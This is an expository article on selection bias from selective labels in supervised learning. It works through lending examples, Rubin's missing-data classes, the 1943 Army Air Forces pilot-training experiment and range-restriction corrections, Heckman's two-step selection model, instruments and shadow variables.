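# Missing Labels Caused by Past Decisions: Selection Bias in Supervised Learning and Its Remedies

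## How a decision rule determines which labels exist

In supervised learning, a program learns to predict an outcome from past cases with recorded outcomes. A bank that wants to predict default gives the program its old loans, each with the borrower's details and a label recording whether the borrower repaid. In many of the fields where people most want such predictions, an earlier decision determined which cases could have a label. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it lends the money, and a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. Employers never learn how rejected candidates would have done the job. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, gave this situation its current name, selective labels.

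Statisticians classify this problem as selection bias, the distortion that arises when the cases in a data set differ systematically from the cases someone wants to draw conclusions about. Pollsters and medical researchers face it too. Here, though, the loan officer or judge who selected the cases was trying to predict the same outcome that the model now has to predict, so selection and outcome are related from the start. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this relationship makes the usual corrections for selection bias a poor fit.

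### What a model trains on

X stands for all the recorded features of a case that the model can use, such as income, past arrears and length of employment. U stands for private information, which the decision-maker knew or sensed but which was never recorded. D is the decision, 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. Y is the outcome, with Y = 1 for a bad outcome such as a default or a failure to appear in court. The decision policy is the rule or person that turns X, and perhaps U, into D.

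The file contains the value of Y when D = 1 and a blank when D = 0. The notation assumes that a rejected applicant still has an outcome, namely what would have happened if the loan had been granted. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also allows for a reading in which a rejected person has no outcome, and some decisions change the outcome as well as revealing it.

A lender trains its model on the rows with D = 1 and then applies the model to everyone who walks in. It wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of default given the recorded features. Training gives it P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance of default given the recorded features and the fact that somebody once said yes. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe these as answers to two different questions. In lending terms, one is whether an applicant like this will default, and the other is whether an applicant like this will default *given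 that a loan officer thought them worth a loan*. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X) × [ P(D = 1 | X, Y = 1) / P(D = 1 | X) ]

The fraction in brackets compares how often the policy accepted people with those features who would default with how often it accepted anyone with those features. If the fraction equals 1, the lender gets the default probability it wanted. If the policy was good at spotting future defaulters using information missing from the file, the fraction is below 1 and the trained model will understate the risk. If the policy never accepted anyone with those features, the denominator is zero and the left-hand side is undefined.

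### Rubin's kinds of missing data

Statisticians developed the vocabulary for this problem decades before machine learning researchers needed it. According to Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, analysts commonly assumed until the mid-1970s that missing data were missing totally at random. Donald Rubin's *Missing at Random* (1973), a short draft for the Educational Testing Service, observed that most articles on missing values ignored the process that caused them, and set out to find when that was legitimate. Rubin answered the question in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). For likelihood-based inference, an analyst may ignore the process if the data are "missing at random" and the parameters that govern the missingness are distinct from those that govern the data.

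Data are missing at random when, given what the analyst can see, the chance that the gaps occur does not depend on the missing values. Writers now usually sort missing data into three kinds based on this condition. The lending examples below come from a presentation by Feelders.

| Kind | In words | In symbols | A lender that does this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Acceptance has no link to anything about the applicant | P(D = 1 \| X, Y) = P(D = 1) | tosses a coin |
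| Missing at random | Among applicants with the same recorded features, acceptance has no link to the outcome | P(D = 1 \| X, Y) = P(D = 1 \| X) | rejects everyone whose score falls below a cutoff |
| Missing not at random | Even among applicants with the same recorded features, acceptance is linked to the outcome | P(D = 1 \| X, Y) ≠ P(D = 1 \| X) | uses a cutoff but sometimes overrides it for reasons outside the file |

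Rubin's 1976 paper did not mention "missing completely at random", although textbooks tend to credit it with all three classes. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin wrote of data being "observed at random" instead. Banasik and Crook, in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection*, take the three classes from a 1987 textbook by Little and Rubin. They treat only two as relevant to credit, since lenders do not normally grant loans at random.

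Seaman and colleagues found a second source of confusion. Rubin's definition covered only the pattern of missing data that actually occurred, whereas most later authors mean a stronger condition that covers every pattern that could have occurred. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the stronger condition because it guarantees that estimates converge to the true value as data accumulate. With selective labels, only the outcome can be missing, so the condition is that D and Y are independent given X, which is the middle row of the table.

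The word "random" causes confusion because a cutoff is not random. Van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale that loses more readings on soft surfaces than on hard ones. If someone recorded the surface each time, the lost readings are missing at random, because the surface accounts for the losses. If the scale fails more often under heavy objects, the lost readings are missing not at random, and the remaining ones are too light on average. The classification therefore depends on which variables were recorded as well as on why the readings were lost.

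### When the policy used only the file and ruled nobody out

Lenders, courts and their critics often use the single term "biased training data" for at least three different situations, which need different remedies.

In the mildest case, the policy used only X and gave every kind of applicant some chance. Suppose a lender accepts 90% of applicants with steady jobs and 30% of those without, choosing at random within each group. Among people without steady jobs, future defaulters and future repayers were accepted at the same rate, so the fraction in the formula equals 1, and the 30% who got loans are representative of the 70% who did not. The requirement that every kind of case has some chance of acceptance is called overlap, or positivity. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) define it as an acceptance probability that stays above some fixed positive number for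 every combination of features.

Accepted borrowers as a whole still differ from applicants as a whole. Suppose 5% of 1,000 applicants with steady jobs would default, and 25% of 1,000 applicants without steady jobs would. The lender makes 900 loans to the first group and 300 to the second, and 45 + 75 = 120 of those 1,200 loans default, a rate of 10%. The rate across all 2,000 applicants would be 15%. The default rate within each group is correct, but the loans overrepresent applicants with steady jobs, so the lender can correct the average by weighting each group by its share of applicants instead of its share of loans.

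### When the policy was a fixed cutoff

Now suppose the lender rejects everyone with a credit score below 600 and accepts everyone else, with no exceptions. Labels are still missing at random, because applicants with the same score all get the same decision, so the decision cannot be linked to the outcome once the score is fixed. But there is no overlap, because applicants below 600 never get loans. The data therefore contain no repayment outcomes for applicants with a score of 550, for example.

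A model will still produce predictions for applicants below the cutoff by extending the pattern it found above it. Suppose 2% of borrowers default at a score of 800, 4% at 700 and 8% at 600. If the rate doubles with every hundred points lost, it reaches 32% at a score of 400. If instead the increase grows by two percentage points each time, from 2 to 4 to 6 to 8, the rate reaches 22%. Both patterns fit the loans the lender made, so choosing between them requires an assumption about the shape of the curve that the loan data can't provide.

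De-Arteaga and colleagues think selective labels normally leave some kinds of cases with no labels at all, even when the decision-makers had no private information. The cases that never get a label are the ones experts find easy to reject. The paper gives the example of New Hampshire, where a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Weighting methods let each labelled case count for several similar unlabelled ones, so they cannot correct for kinds of cases that have no labelled examples.

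The damage this does in practice varies. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined 83,311 referrals, concerning 47,305 children, to the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, between 2010 and 2014. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and only the investigated ones have a recorded outcome, which is whether the child goes into care within 730 days. The researchers trained one model to predict the workers' decisions and another to predict placement in care. On the real records, the two models largely agreed about the few calls that workers were nearly certain to screen out, and the placement model gave those calls fairly low scores. The researchers then altered the data so that only calls with a better than 90% chance of investigation could keep their labels, and set every other call to "screened out, no placement". Trained on the altered data, the placement model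 extrapolated badly to the calls that the simulated workers had confidently and, by construction, correctly screened out.

The cutoff can also come from a model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a decision-maker who deploys a model, accepts everyone whose score clears a threshold, and sees outcomes only for them. Each retraining therefore uses the cases that the previous version accepted.

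### When the policy used something outside the file

In the remaining situation the decision-maker acted on U. A single example shows what this does, and it needs nothing beyond arithmetic.

Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have identical recorded features, so a model cannot tell them apart. A loan officer meets them all, and 500 make a good impression and the rest a poor one. These impressions predict default, though imperfectly. In the first group 10% would default, compared with 40% in the second. The officer accepts 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and does not record why.

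| | Good impression | Poor impression | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Would default if accepted | 50 (10%) | 200 (40%) | 250 (25%) |
| Accepted | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Accepted and default | 40 | 40 | 80 (16%) |
| Rejected | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Rejected, would have defaulted | 10 | 160 | 170 (34%) |

The lender's records contain 500 loans to people of this description and 80 defaults, a rate of 16%. The true rate among all such applicants is 25%. The officer accepted 80 of the 250 people who would default, or 32%, and 50% of applicants overall. The fraction in the formula is therefore 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64, and 25% × 0.64 = 16%.

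Now the lender replaces the officer with a model and approves anyone whose predicted chance of default is under 20%. The model predicts 16% for all 1,000 applicants, so the lender approves them all. It expects 160 defaults and gets 250, because the 500 applicants the officer would have refused default at a rate of 34%.

Here, the outcomes of accepted applicants are a misleading guide to those of rejected applicants with the same recorded features, which distinguishes missing not at random from the other two situations. There is overlap, since half of the people with these features got loans, and the mix of features is the same in both groups because everyone has the same ones.

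The error can also reverse the ranking of groups by risk. If a second group of applicants had slightly better files, and the officer approved all of them, their recorded default rate would match their true rate of, say, 18%. A model trained on both groups would rank the group the officer selected from as safer, because its recorded rate is 16%, although its true rate is 25%. Recorded rates understate risk most for the kinds of applicants on whom the officer used the most discretion, and those may well be the borderline applicants on whom a lender most wants advice.

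Private information biases the model only to the extent that it predicts the outcome. If the officer's impressions had not predicted default, so that 25% of each group would default, then 25% of the accepted applicants would have defaulted too, and the labels would have been missing at random even though the officer relied on those impressions. If the officer had instead misjudged applicants, accepting 20% of the good prospects and 80% of the poor ones, 34% of those accepted would have defaulted, and the model would have overestimated the risk of default.

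If the officer had ticked a box for "good impression", the impression would have moved from U into X, and this would have been the mild case. The lender would then find default rates of 10% among ticked applicants (40 of 400) and 40% among unticked ones (40 of 100), and recover the correct average of 25%. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, make the same point formally. They assume that acceptance is unrelated to the outcome once both X and U are fixed, so adjusting for both would remove the bias, but they note that a lender cannot adjust for an unrecorded U.

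It is always relevant to record what the officer acted on, but adding other variables without a reason can backfire. Mathur and colleagues show that an extra variable, even one with no missing values, can break a missing-at-random condition that held without it. Suppose the officer favoured employees of a local factory without recording it, and that these employees are no better or worse at repaying than anyone else. Suppose also that people open a savings account at the branch either because the factory pays wages there or because they are thrifty. Among account holders, those who do not work at the factory are then more likely to be thrifty. Once the lender sorts applicants by whether they hold an account, acceptance therefore becomes linked to thrift and, through it, to default. Mathur and colleagues found a case of this type in a Stockholm health survey, where their analysis indicated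 that income should not be among the added variables and that including it shrank the estimated effects towards zero.

Real lenders often combine a cutoff with overrides, as in Feelders's example of data missing not at random, and the combination causes worse problems than either part alone. The few applicants below the cutoff who get loans make the data appear to have overlap, but an officer saw a special reason to make an exception for each of them. If they repay well, the lender may conclude that its cutoff is too strict and lower it for everyone.

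### Why more loans and a held-out test do not reveal the error

A larger sample reduces sampling error but not the gap between accepted and rejected applicants. With 500 loans, the 16% figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. If the officer decided in the same way on a million applicants like these, the resulting 500,000 loans would shrink the margin to about a tenth of a point, but the estimate would still be around 16%, nine points from the true figure. Chen and colleagues state the general result that, as the sample grows, a classifier's error rate on labelled cases converges on its error rate among the accepted, which differs from its error rate in the population.

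Better analysis of the same records cannot find the gap either. If the 500 rejected applicants would instead have defaulted at 16%, just like the accepted, the lender's records would be identical, because only the missing outcomes would differ. This is why Ulichney and Coston call the missing-at-random assumption not directly testable, while overlap is partly testable because a lender can search its records for kinds of applicant it has never accepted. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range for an algorithm's performance when the decision-maker may have seen information that isn't in the records. It derives an exact figure by assuming both missing at random and strict overlap.

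The standard safeguard in machine learning is to set aside some labelled cases as a test set, train on the rest, and check the model's predictions on the test set. Under selective labels, the developer can only set aside accepted cases, so the test set has the same bias as the training data because the same officer selected both. If the developer holds back 100 of the officer's 500 loans, about 16 of them will default, as the model predicted, and the model passes the test. A classifier that labels all these applicants "will repay" is wrong about 16% of the time on the test set but 25% of the time on the applicants the lender will encounter.

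De-Arteaga and colleagues saw this in their altered hotline data. The model trained only on observed outcomes did very poorly over part of its range, but testing it on the labelled calls did not reveal this. The problem appeared only when the researchers added the confidently screened-out calls to the test, with the workers' verdict as the label. Hospitals face the same problem when doctors' treatment decisions determine which patients ever show whether they would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores predictions of neurological recovery against the patient's outcome where it is certain, and against experts' best guesses for the rest. Those guesses are imperfect, but they cover patients whom the ordinary test leaves out.

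A new model can be checked against past decisions only where those decisions produced labels. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the author's work as a graduate student for a company that wanted to improve its microlending with machine learning. When a loan officer had lent and the model would have refused, the repayment records showed which was right, but when the officer had refused and the model would have lent, there was no loan and so no record. It is therefore fairly easy to check a model that is stricter than the previous decision-maker, but not a more generous one, which is what lenders want if they hope to extend credit to more people.

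Errors in evaluating a model may do more harm than errors in training it. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi and Lessmann, 2024) developed corrections for both stages of credit scoring and found the evaluation correction much more promising. The results suggest that a lender would raise its profit by about 8% if it used the corrected evaluation to decide what share of applicants to accept.

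## 1944: the Army Air Forces train pilot applicants regardless of their scores

During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces accepted pilot applicants whom its own rule would have rejected so that it could see how they turned out, something lenders rarely do.

From January 1942 the Army Air Forces selected aircrew by aptitude test. Applicants first took the Qualifying Examination, a paper test which rejected between a quarter and a half of those who took it, depending on the period. Those who passed took a longer battery of paper and apparatus tests, which psychologists combined into a score from 1 to 9 called a stanine, short for "standard nine". Each man got separate stanines for pilot, navigator and bombardier. At first the service used stanines only to decide which job suited each man, but in December 1942 it set a minimum score, then kept raising the minimum until about 70% of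 those who took the battery failed to qualify. As a result, the service had no training records for the kind of man the tests had eliminated (DuBois, 1947, *The Classification Program*).

### Planning and recruitment

John Flanagan, the chief of the psychology programme, proposed the experiment in May 1943. In *The Aviation Psychology Program in the Army Air Forces*, Flanagan (1948) recalls that some officers thought it unwise to look for defects in procedures that seemed to be working, and that others wanted to leave such research for peacetime. Another pointed out that the psychologists were asking to raise the minimum stanine and ignore it at the same time. The Air Staff approved the study in June.

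The psychologists already had formulas for estimating how well a test would work in an unselected group. Robert Thorndike, who wrote the account of the experiment in DuBois's volume, gave reasons for not relying on them. Laymen would find real results more convincing than calculations, and statisticians needed to check the assumptions behind the formulas.

About 40 examining boards recruited the men between August and October 1943. They offered applicants the chance to skip a college course and reach flying school months sooner, with better pay. A board accepted anyone aged 18 to 27 who signed up, passed the physical examination and had no criminal record, whatever his score on the Qualifying Examination. The experiment also set aside the examiners' personal judgement. Headquarters told the surgeons not to reject men because of an interview about temperament, although a few did so anyway.

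The men knew they were skipping college, but according to DuBois, nothing indicated they knew their test scores had been set aside. Headquarters kept the stanines off their service records and mixed the men in with ordinary cadets, so instructors could not look up who had scored badly.

Accounts of the experiment give its size as "about 1,000" or 1,143, and both have a basis in the reports. The quotas added up to 1,450 men. The boards recruited 1,311, of whom 1,275 took the classification tests and 1,143 entered pilot training. The psychologists calculated the main correlations from 1,036 men or slightly fewer, excluding those who dropped out for medical or administrative reasons.

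The share who would normally have been rejected also depends on which rejection rule is applied. A history published by SIOP, the professional society of industrial and organizational psychologists, puts it at 42%, the share who failed the Qualifying Examination. By November 1943 a pilot also needed a stanine of at least 5, and about 60% of the men tested scored lower.

### What happened to the low scorers

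Of the 1,143 men, 265 graduated. Flanagan gives the results for the top and bottom of the scale, and the middle row follows by subtraction.

| Pilot stanine | Entered training | Graduated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | 199 | 113 | 57% |
| 4 to 6 | 502 | 136 | 27% |
| 1 to 3 | 442 | 16 | 4% |
| All | 1,143 | 265 | 23% |

None of the 150 men with a stanine of 1 graduated. The Qualifying Examination was a cruder but still useful guide. Of the 520 recruits who failed it, 45 became pilots, compared with 211 of the 751 who passed.

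The tests had screened the other students at these schools, and Flanagan says that better entrants had allowed the schools to raise their standards. A school full of unscreened men might therefore have passed more of them. But the ranking is hard to dispute, since the instructors grading these men didn't have their scores.

Twenty of the men had aircraft accidents in training, and four of the accidents were fatal. The four pilots involved had stanines between 4 and 6, and three of them were breaking flying regulations at the time.

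### Why selection shrinks a correlation

Psychologists judged a test by its correlation with graduating, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. (The sign would flip if Y = 1 meant the bad outcome, as in the previous section.) Because flying school recorded only pass or fail, they used a version of the correlation that assumes flying ability is unobserved and normally distributed, and that students pass if their ability exceeds a threshold.

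Thorndike (1947), in *Problems and Techniques*, compared the whole group with the 136 men who would have qualified at the end of the war, when the standards were a pass on the Qualifying Examination and a pilot stanine of at least 7.

| Test | All 1,036 men | The 136 who qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot stanine | .64 | .18 |
| General Information | .46 | .20 |
| Instrument Comprehension | .45 | .27 |
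| Mechanical Principles | .44 | .03 |
| Complex Coordination | .40 | −.03 |
| Arithmetic Reasoning | .27 | .18 |
| Finger Dexterity | .18 | .00 |

Someone with only the right-hand column would conclude that the stanine barely worked and that the Instrument Comprehension test was better. The stanine's correlation fell the most because the stanine was the score used to select applicants. Less strict selection lowered it less. DuBois gives the stanine's correlation as .59 among men who had only had to pass the Qualifying Examination.

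This effect is called range restriction, and it occurs when the people being compared have similar scores. In the whole group, a correlation of .64 means that the stanine accounted for .64², or 41%, of the variance in flying ability, leaving 59% to other factors. When an officer followed up 31 men whose stanines had been badly wrong, the explanations he found were mostly motivation, emotional maturity and the quality of the instructor.

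Selection reduces the variance due to the score but not the remaining variance. The standard deviation of the pilot stanine was 2.04 among all the men tested. Among those with a 7, 8 or 9 it works out at about 0.70, because most of them had a 7. The first figure is 2.9 times the second, so the variance due to the score falls by a factor of 2.9², or 8.4, from 41 units to about 5. The other 59 units remain, so the stanine now accounts for 5 units in 64, a correlation of about .28.

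Thorndike's figure was .18. With only 136 men, chance could easily move it by 0.2 either way, so the two figures are compatible.

### The correction formula

Karl Pearson published a way to run this calculation backwards in 1903. Let r be the correlation among the accepted, and let k be the standard deviation of the score among all applicants divided by its standard deviation among the accepted. The estimated correlation among all applicants is

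r' = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

To see why, we can measure the outcome in units that give it a variance of 1 among the accepted applicants. The score then contributes r² of that variance, and everything else contributes 1 − r². Restoring the full range of scores changes the standard deviation of the score's contribution from r to rk and leaves everything else the same. The outcome's variance among all applicants is therefore r²k² + 1 − r², and the correlation is rk divided by the square root of that variance.

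With r = .18 and k = 2.9, the numerator is .52, the denominator is √1.24 = 1.11, and r' is .47. The correction recovers more than half of the loss, but .47 is still well below .64. The formula also magnifies sampling error. If the uncorrected correlation could be anywhere from −.02 to .38, the corrected one could be anywhere from just below zero to .77.

The correction remains a live subject in the Air Force. Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, draw lessons from 20 scenarios.

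### What the formula assumes

The formula depends on three conditions. The average outcome must change with the score along a straight line. The spread of outcomes around that line must be the same at every score. Selection must have used only the recorded score, which makes the labels missing at random.

Under these conditions, selection does not change the slope of the line. On a graph of outcomes against scores, rejecting everyone below a cutoff removes the points on the left and leaves the others in place. The average outcome at a stanine of 8 stays the same, and so does the gap between the averages at 7 and 8. A line fitted to the remaining points estimates the same slope, though less precisely. The correlation changes because it measures the slope relative to the total spread of scores and outcomes, which the cutoff has changed.

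As with the lender's credit scores, a normal year's records can't be used to check the line below the cutoff, but the experiment's figures can. Suppose the service had trained only men with stanines of 4 or more. Graduation rates in the two upper bands rise by about 11 percentage points per stanine, and extending that line to the bottom band predicts a rate of about −4%, which is impossible. The S-shaped curve based on a bell-shaped distribution of ability predicts about 8%. The true rate was 4%. Either prediction would have led the service to reject these men, but the difference between 4% and 8% would matter to a lender setting an interest rate.

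Overrides like the loan officer's violate the third condition. If a flight surgeon had admitted low scorers who impressed him, and had been right about them, the slope would have been flatter, and the change could not have been detected from k.

The formula also assumes that failing the course means the same thing in a selected class as in an unselected one. Thorndike doubted this, because the schools were under pressure to fail a standard proportion of students. As the entrants improved, reasons other than flying skill increasingly decided who failed.

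The pass/fail outcome caused another problem, because the ordinary version of the correlation assumes that ability follows a bell curve. If ability follows a bell curve among all applicants, it can't also follow one among those left after a cut. When Thorndike's colleagues tried the formula on artificial data, it understated the true correlation by up to 20%. On real data from about 137,000 men in 20 classes in the first stage of flying school, it raised the median correlation from .41 to .52, and an alternative method that avoided the problem gave .50. The most comparable figure from the experiment is the .59 for men who had passed the Qualifying Examination, though it also counts failures in ground school.

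The formula also handles only the simplest case. Checking a single test when men were selected by stanine needs a second version, which uses the correlations of the stanine with both the test and the outcome. Men who reached advanced training had passed several cuts in a row. Thorndike says that these more complicated cases came up most often, and that he knew of no better procedure for them.

### What the rejected men's outcomes added

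A school can avoid range restriction without accepting everyone. *Validity of the GRE without Restriction of Range* reports on a psychology department that admitted doctoral students without regard to their scores on the Graduate Record Examination. Scores varied as much among the 138 students who enrolled as among all 204 applicants, and the scores correlated with performance at .55 to .70, well above the usual figures. But the department had no grades for the other 66 applicants, so if it chose its students by some other sign of promise, the problem of private information remains.

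Because the Army had outcomes for men at every score, including men any of its rules would have rejected, it could test rules on them afterward. An Army Air Forces booklet compares four rules: no screening, the pre-war requirement of two years of college and a satisfactory interview, and the test standards of November 1943 and November 1944.

The band figures allow a rough version of that comparison, leaving the Qualifying Examination aside. With no screening, the service had to train about 430 men to get 100 pilots. A minimum stanine of 7 would have reduced that to about 180, but the service would have needed about 1,000 applicants to find them. The same minimum would have turned away 152 of the 265 men who earned their wings. A school that applied it would have no training records for those 152 men, and researchers could only estimate their number from a corrected correlation.

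## From 1974: modelling the selection itself

Pearson's correction works only if selection depended entirely on a recorded score. Economists who studied women's wages couldn't assume that. Surveys recorded a woman's wage only if she had a job, and women decided whether to work partly for reasons that surveys didn't record. In 1974 the economist James Heckman published a joint model of the decision to work and the wage, so that data on who worked could help correct the wage estimates.

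The 1974 version was hard to use. Analysts had to search for the parameter values that made the data most probable, and could settle on wrong ones if they started in the wrong place. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977) replaced the search with two standard regressions. Economists call this the Heckman correction, and Heckman's work on selection earned him a Nobel prize in 2000.

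### Two equations with linked errors

Loans fit the same structure. Suppose a lender wants to predict its loss on a loan, in dollars per $100 lent. (The model is simplest for an outcome that can take any value, so default, which is yes or no, can wait.) An outcome equation describes the loss:

Loss = β·X + ε

Here β·X is a weighted sum of the recorded features, and ε is everything else that affects the loss. A selection equation describes the loan officer, who accepts the applicant if

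γ·W + V > 0

W contains X and perhaps other recorded variables that influence the officer. V contains the officer's unrecorded reasons, such as a good impression or a bad mood. V's scale is arbitrary, so the model gives it a standard deviation of 1.

Private information enters both equations. If the officer can sense who will repay, applicants with a high V tend to have a low ε, so their correlation ρ is negative. If the unrecorded reasons are only the officer's moods, ρ is zero and the labels are missing at random.

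### The extra term

Heckman assumed that ε and V together follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. In that case ε splits into a part proportional to V and a part unrelated to it:

ε = ρσV + ξ

where σ is the standard deviation of ε. Selection acts on V and leaves the average of ξ at zero. The average ε among accepted applicants is therefore ρσ times their average V.

Write a for γ·W. The officer accepts when V is above −a, which happens with probability Φ(a), the area under the bell curve to the left of a. To get the average V above that cutoff, we integrate v times the height of the curve, φ(v), from −a upwards, and divide by Φ(a). The slope of the bell curve at v is −vφ(v), so the integral is simply the height of the curve at the cutoff, φ(a). The average V among the accepted is

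λ(a) = φ(a) / Φ(a)

Statisticians call λ the inverse Mills ratio. The average loss on the loans the lender made is then

β·X + ρσλ(a)

The lender wants to estimate β·X, but its records also contain the extra term. The last column below uses σ = 10 and ρ = −0.5.

| Share of such applicants accepted | λ | Loans understate the average loss by |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.06 | $0.30 |
| 84% | 0.29 | $1.40 |
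| 50% | 0.80 | $4.00 |
| 16% | 1.53 | $7.60 |
| 2% | 2.37 | $11.90 |

The bias grows as acceptance becomes rarer, because an applicant with a poor file needs a strong unrecorded reason to get a loan.

In Heckman's account, a regression on the accepted cases leaves out a relevant variable, λ, and variables related to λ pick up its effect. Young children make it less likely that a woman has a job, so the number of children is related to λ. In a regression on working women, children can appear to affect the wage employers offer even if they do not. If everyone has the same chance of acceptance, λ is the same for everyone, and only the regression's intercept is wrong.

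### The two-step procedure

The lender first fits a probit model to all its applicants, including those it rejected, to predict acceptance. A probit is a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that assumes normally distributed errors. The fitted model gives an estimate of a, and so of λ, for each applicant.

The lender then regresses the loss on X and λ, using only the loans it made. The coefficients on X estimate β, and the one on λ estimates ρσ. To predict the loss on a new applicant, the lender uses β·X and drops the λ term, since nobody has selected that applicant yet. A λ coefficient close to zero suggests that private information played little part. The usual standard errors are wrong if there is selection bias, partly because the second regression treats λ as known when the first only estimated it.

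Heckman tried the method on 1,735 married white American women aged 30 to 44, of whom 812 had worked in 1966. He found little sign of selection bias in the wage equation but strong evidence of it in the equation for hours worked. However, the corrected hours equation implied that a 1% rise in wages would increase hours by 4.5%, which he thought too large. The estimates also changed considerably depending on how he treated past work experience.

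### Why the model needs an instrument

Suppose a lender has plenty of money in March and accepts 84% of applicants with a certain set of features. In April it runs short and accepts only 50% of applicants with the same features. Its loans to these applicants lose an average of $4.56 per $100 in March and $2.01 in April.

If the two months' applicants were alike, these averages are enough to work out the true figure. λ rose by 0.51, from 0.29 in March to 0.80 in April, and the average loss fell by $2.55, which is $5.00 per unit of λ. Accepting everyone would make λ zero, so the average loss would be $4.56 + 0.29 × $5.00, or about $6.00.

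The month is an instrument here because it affects who gets a loan and has no other link to losses. If the lender ran short of money because of a recession that also made borrowers more likely to default, the month would be a bad instrument and the answer would be wrong.

The formulas still produce an answer without an instrument, when W contains nothing beyond X. The second regression can then separate the effect of λ from the effects of the features only because λ is a curve and β·X is a straight line. But the curve is nearly straight. As the acceptance rate rises from 31% to 69%, λ falls from 1.14 to 0.51 and stays within about 0.03 of a straight line.

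Suppose the lender has 10,000 loans to applicants whose acceptance rates were spread evenly over that range, and the true coefficient on λ is −5. The estimate would have a standard error of more than 10. With 5,000 loans from March and 5,000 from April, the standard error would be about 0.4.

More data would eventually shrink the larger error, but the estimate would still depend on the exact shape of the curve, which comes from assuming that the errors are normal. If they are not, the method can indicate selection where there is none.

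A lender's application form is unlikely to contain an instrument, because a sensible lender has no reason to base decisions on a feature unrelated to repayment. Instruments tend to come from accidents, such as a funding squeeze or an applicant happening to get a lenient loan officer instead of a strict one.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

To handle default, analysts treat the left side of the outcome equation as a hidden level of financial trouble, and the borrower defaults if it rises above zero. Adding λ to a default regression isn't quite right, because the errors left over after selection no longer follow a bell curve. Analysts instead fit both equations at once. The model gives a probability for each of three outcomes: the applicant was rejected, was accepted and defaulted, or was accepted and repaid. Analysts then choose the β, γ and ρ that make all the applicants' observed outcomes most probable.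 This model is called a bivariate probit with sample selection. Boyes, Hoffman and Low used it on credit applications in 1989, as did Greene in 1998.

The loan officer in the first section accepted half of 1,000 applicants with identical files, and 16% of the accepted ones defaulted. The true default rate was 25%, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.35. But a ρ of zero would produce the same records if the true rate were 16%, and so would a ρ of −0.6 if the true rate were about 35%. With only one kind of applicant and no instrument, we can't tell from the records which case is true.

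Lenders have tested selection models of this kind on their own data. Chen and Åstebro (2005) wrote in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach for Reject Inference* that the results showed "little promise".

### Shadow variables

Statisticians found another kind of variable that can serve the same purpose, called a shadow variable. It predicts the outcome but has no effect on acceptance once we know the outcome and the other features.

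| | Instrument | Shadow variable |
|---|---|---|
| Link to acceptance | Affects it | None, among applicants with the same outcome and other features |
| Link to the outcome | None, except through acceptance | Predicts it |
| What it provides | Groups with the same risk that the lender treated differently | Groups with different risk that the lender treated the same way |

Chu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Causal Decision Making with One-Sided Feedback* that instruments are hard to find because an instrument must be unrelated to all of the decision-maker's private information. A shadow variable can be related to that information, as long as the two are related only through the outcome. In their example, an employer ignores age when hiring, so age can serve as a shadow variable if it is related to how well people do the job.

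The loan officer's 1,000 applicants show how the calculation works. The officer accepted 32% of the future defaulters and 56% of the future repayers, but the lender doesn't know either figure. Suppose a separate form, which the officer never saw, recorded that 500 applicants rent and 500 own a home. Suppose also that renters default more often and that the officer was equally good at spotting defaulters in both groups.

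| | Applicants | Accepted, defaulted | Accepted, repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 500 | 64 | 168 |
| Owners | 500 | 16 | 252 |

Each accepted defaulter should stand for some number of defaulters among all applicants, and each accepted repayer for some number of repayers. Call these weights w₁ and w₀. The weighted loans have to add up to the right number of applicants in each group:

64w₁ + 168w₀ = 500

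16w₁ + 252w₀ = 500

The solution is w₁ = 1/0.32 = 3.125 and w₀ = 1/0.56 ≈ 1.786. The 80 recorded defaults then represent 80 × 3.125 = 250, the true number. The lender has worked out how well its officer screened applicants without seeing any rejected applicant's outcome.

With more features, the lender writes the acceptance probability as a formula, π(X, Y), with one unknown for the baseline, one for each feature and one for the outcome. It then requires that, for any quantity h recorded for all applicants,

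the sum of h/π(X, Y) over accepted applicants = the sum of h over all applicants

Setting h to 1, and then to each feature in turn, gives one equation fewer than there are unknowns, and the shadow variable supplies the missing equation.

### When the shadow variable is weak

Now suppose renting barely predicts default, so that 130 renters and 120 owners would default. The same officer would accept about 42 renters who default and 207 who repay, and 38 owners who default and 213 who repay. The two equations are now almost identical, and solving them gives an estimate of 222 defaults. If one of the 80 accepted defaulters had been a renter instead of an owner, the estimate would be 160. If one had been an owner instead of a renter, it would be 364. In the earlier version, the same changes would move the estimate only from 250 to 242 or 258.

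Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, studies this problem in general. Earlier work mostly treated a shadow variable as either related to the outcome or not. In Bücker's simulations, a shadow variable with a correlation of only 0.05 with the unexplained part of the outcome still identifies the answer in principle. But with 8,000 cases, conventional 95% intervals for the effect of the outcome on selection contained the true value only about 90% of the time. Intervals that allow for a weak shadow variable contained it 95% of the time, but only 7% of them had limits at both ends, compared with 89% when the correlation was 0.5.

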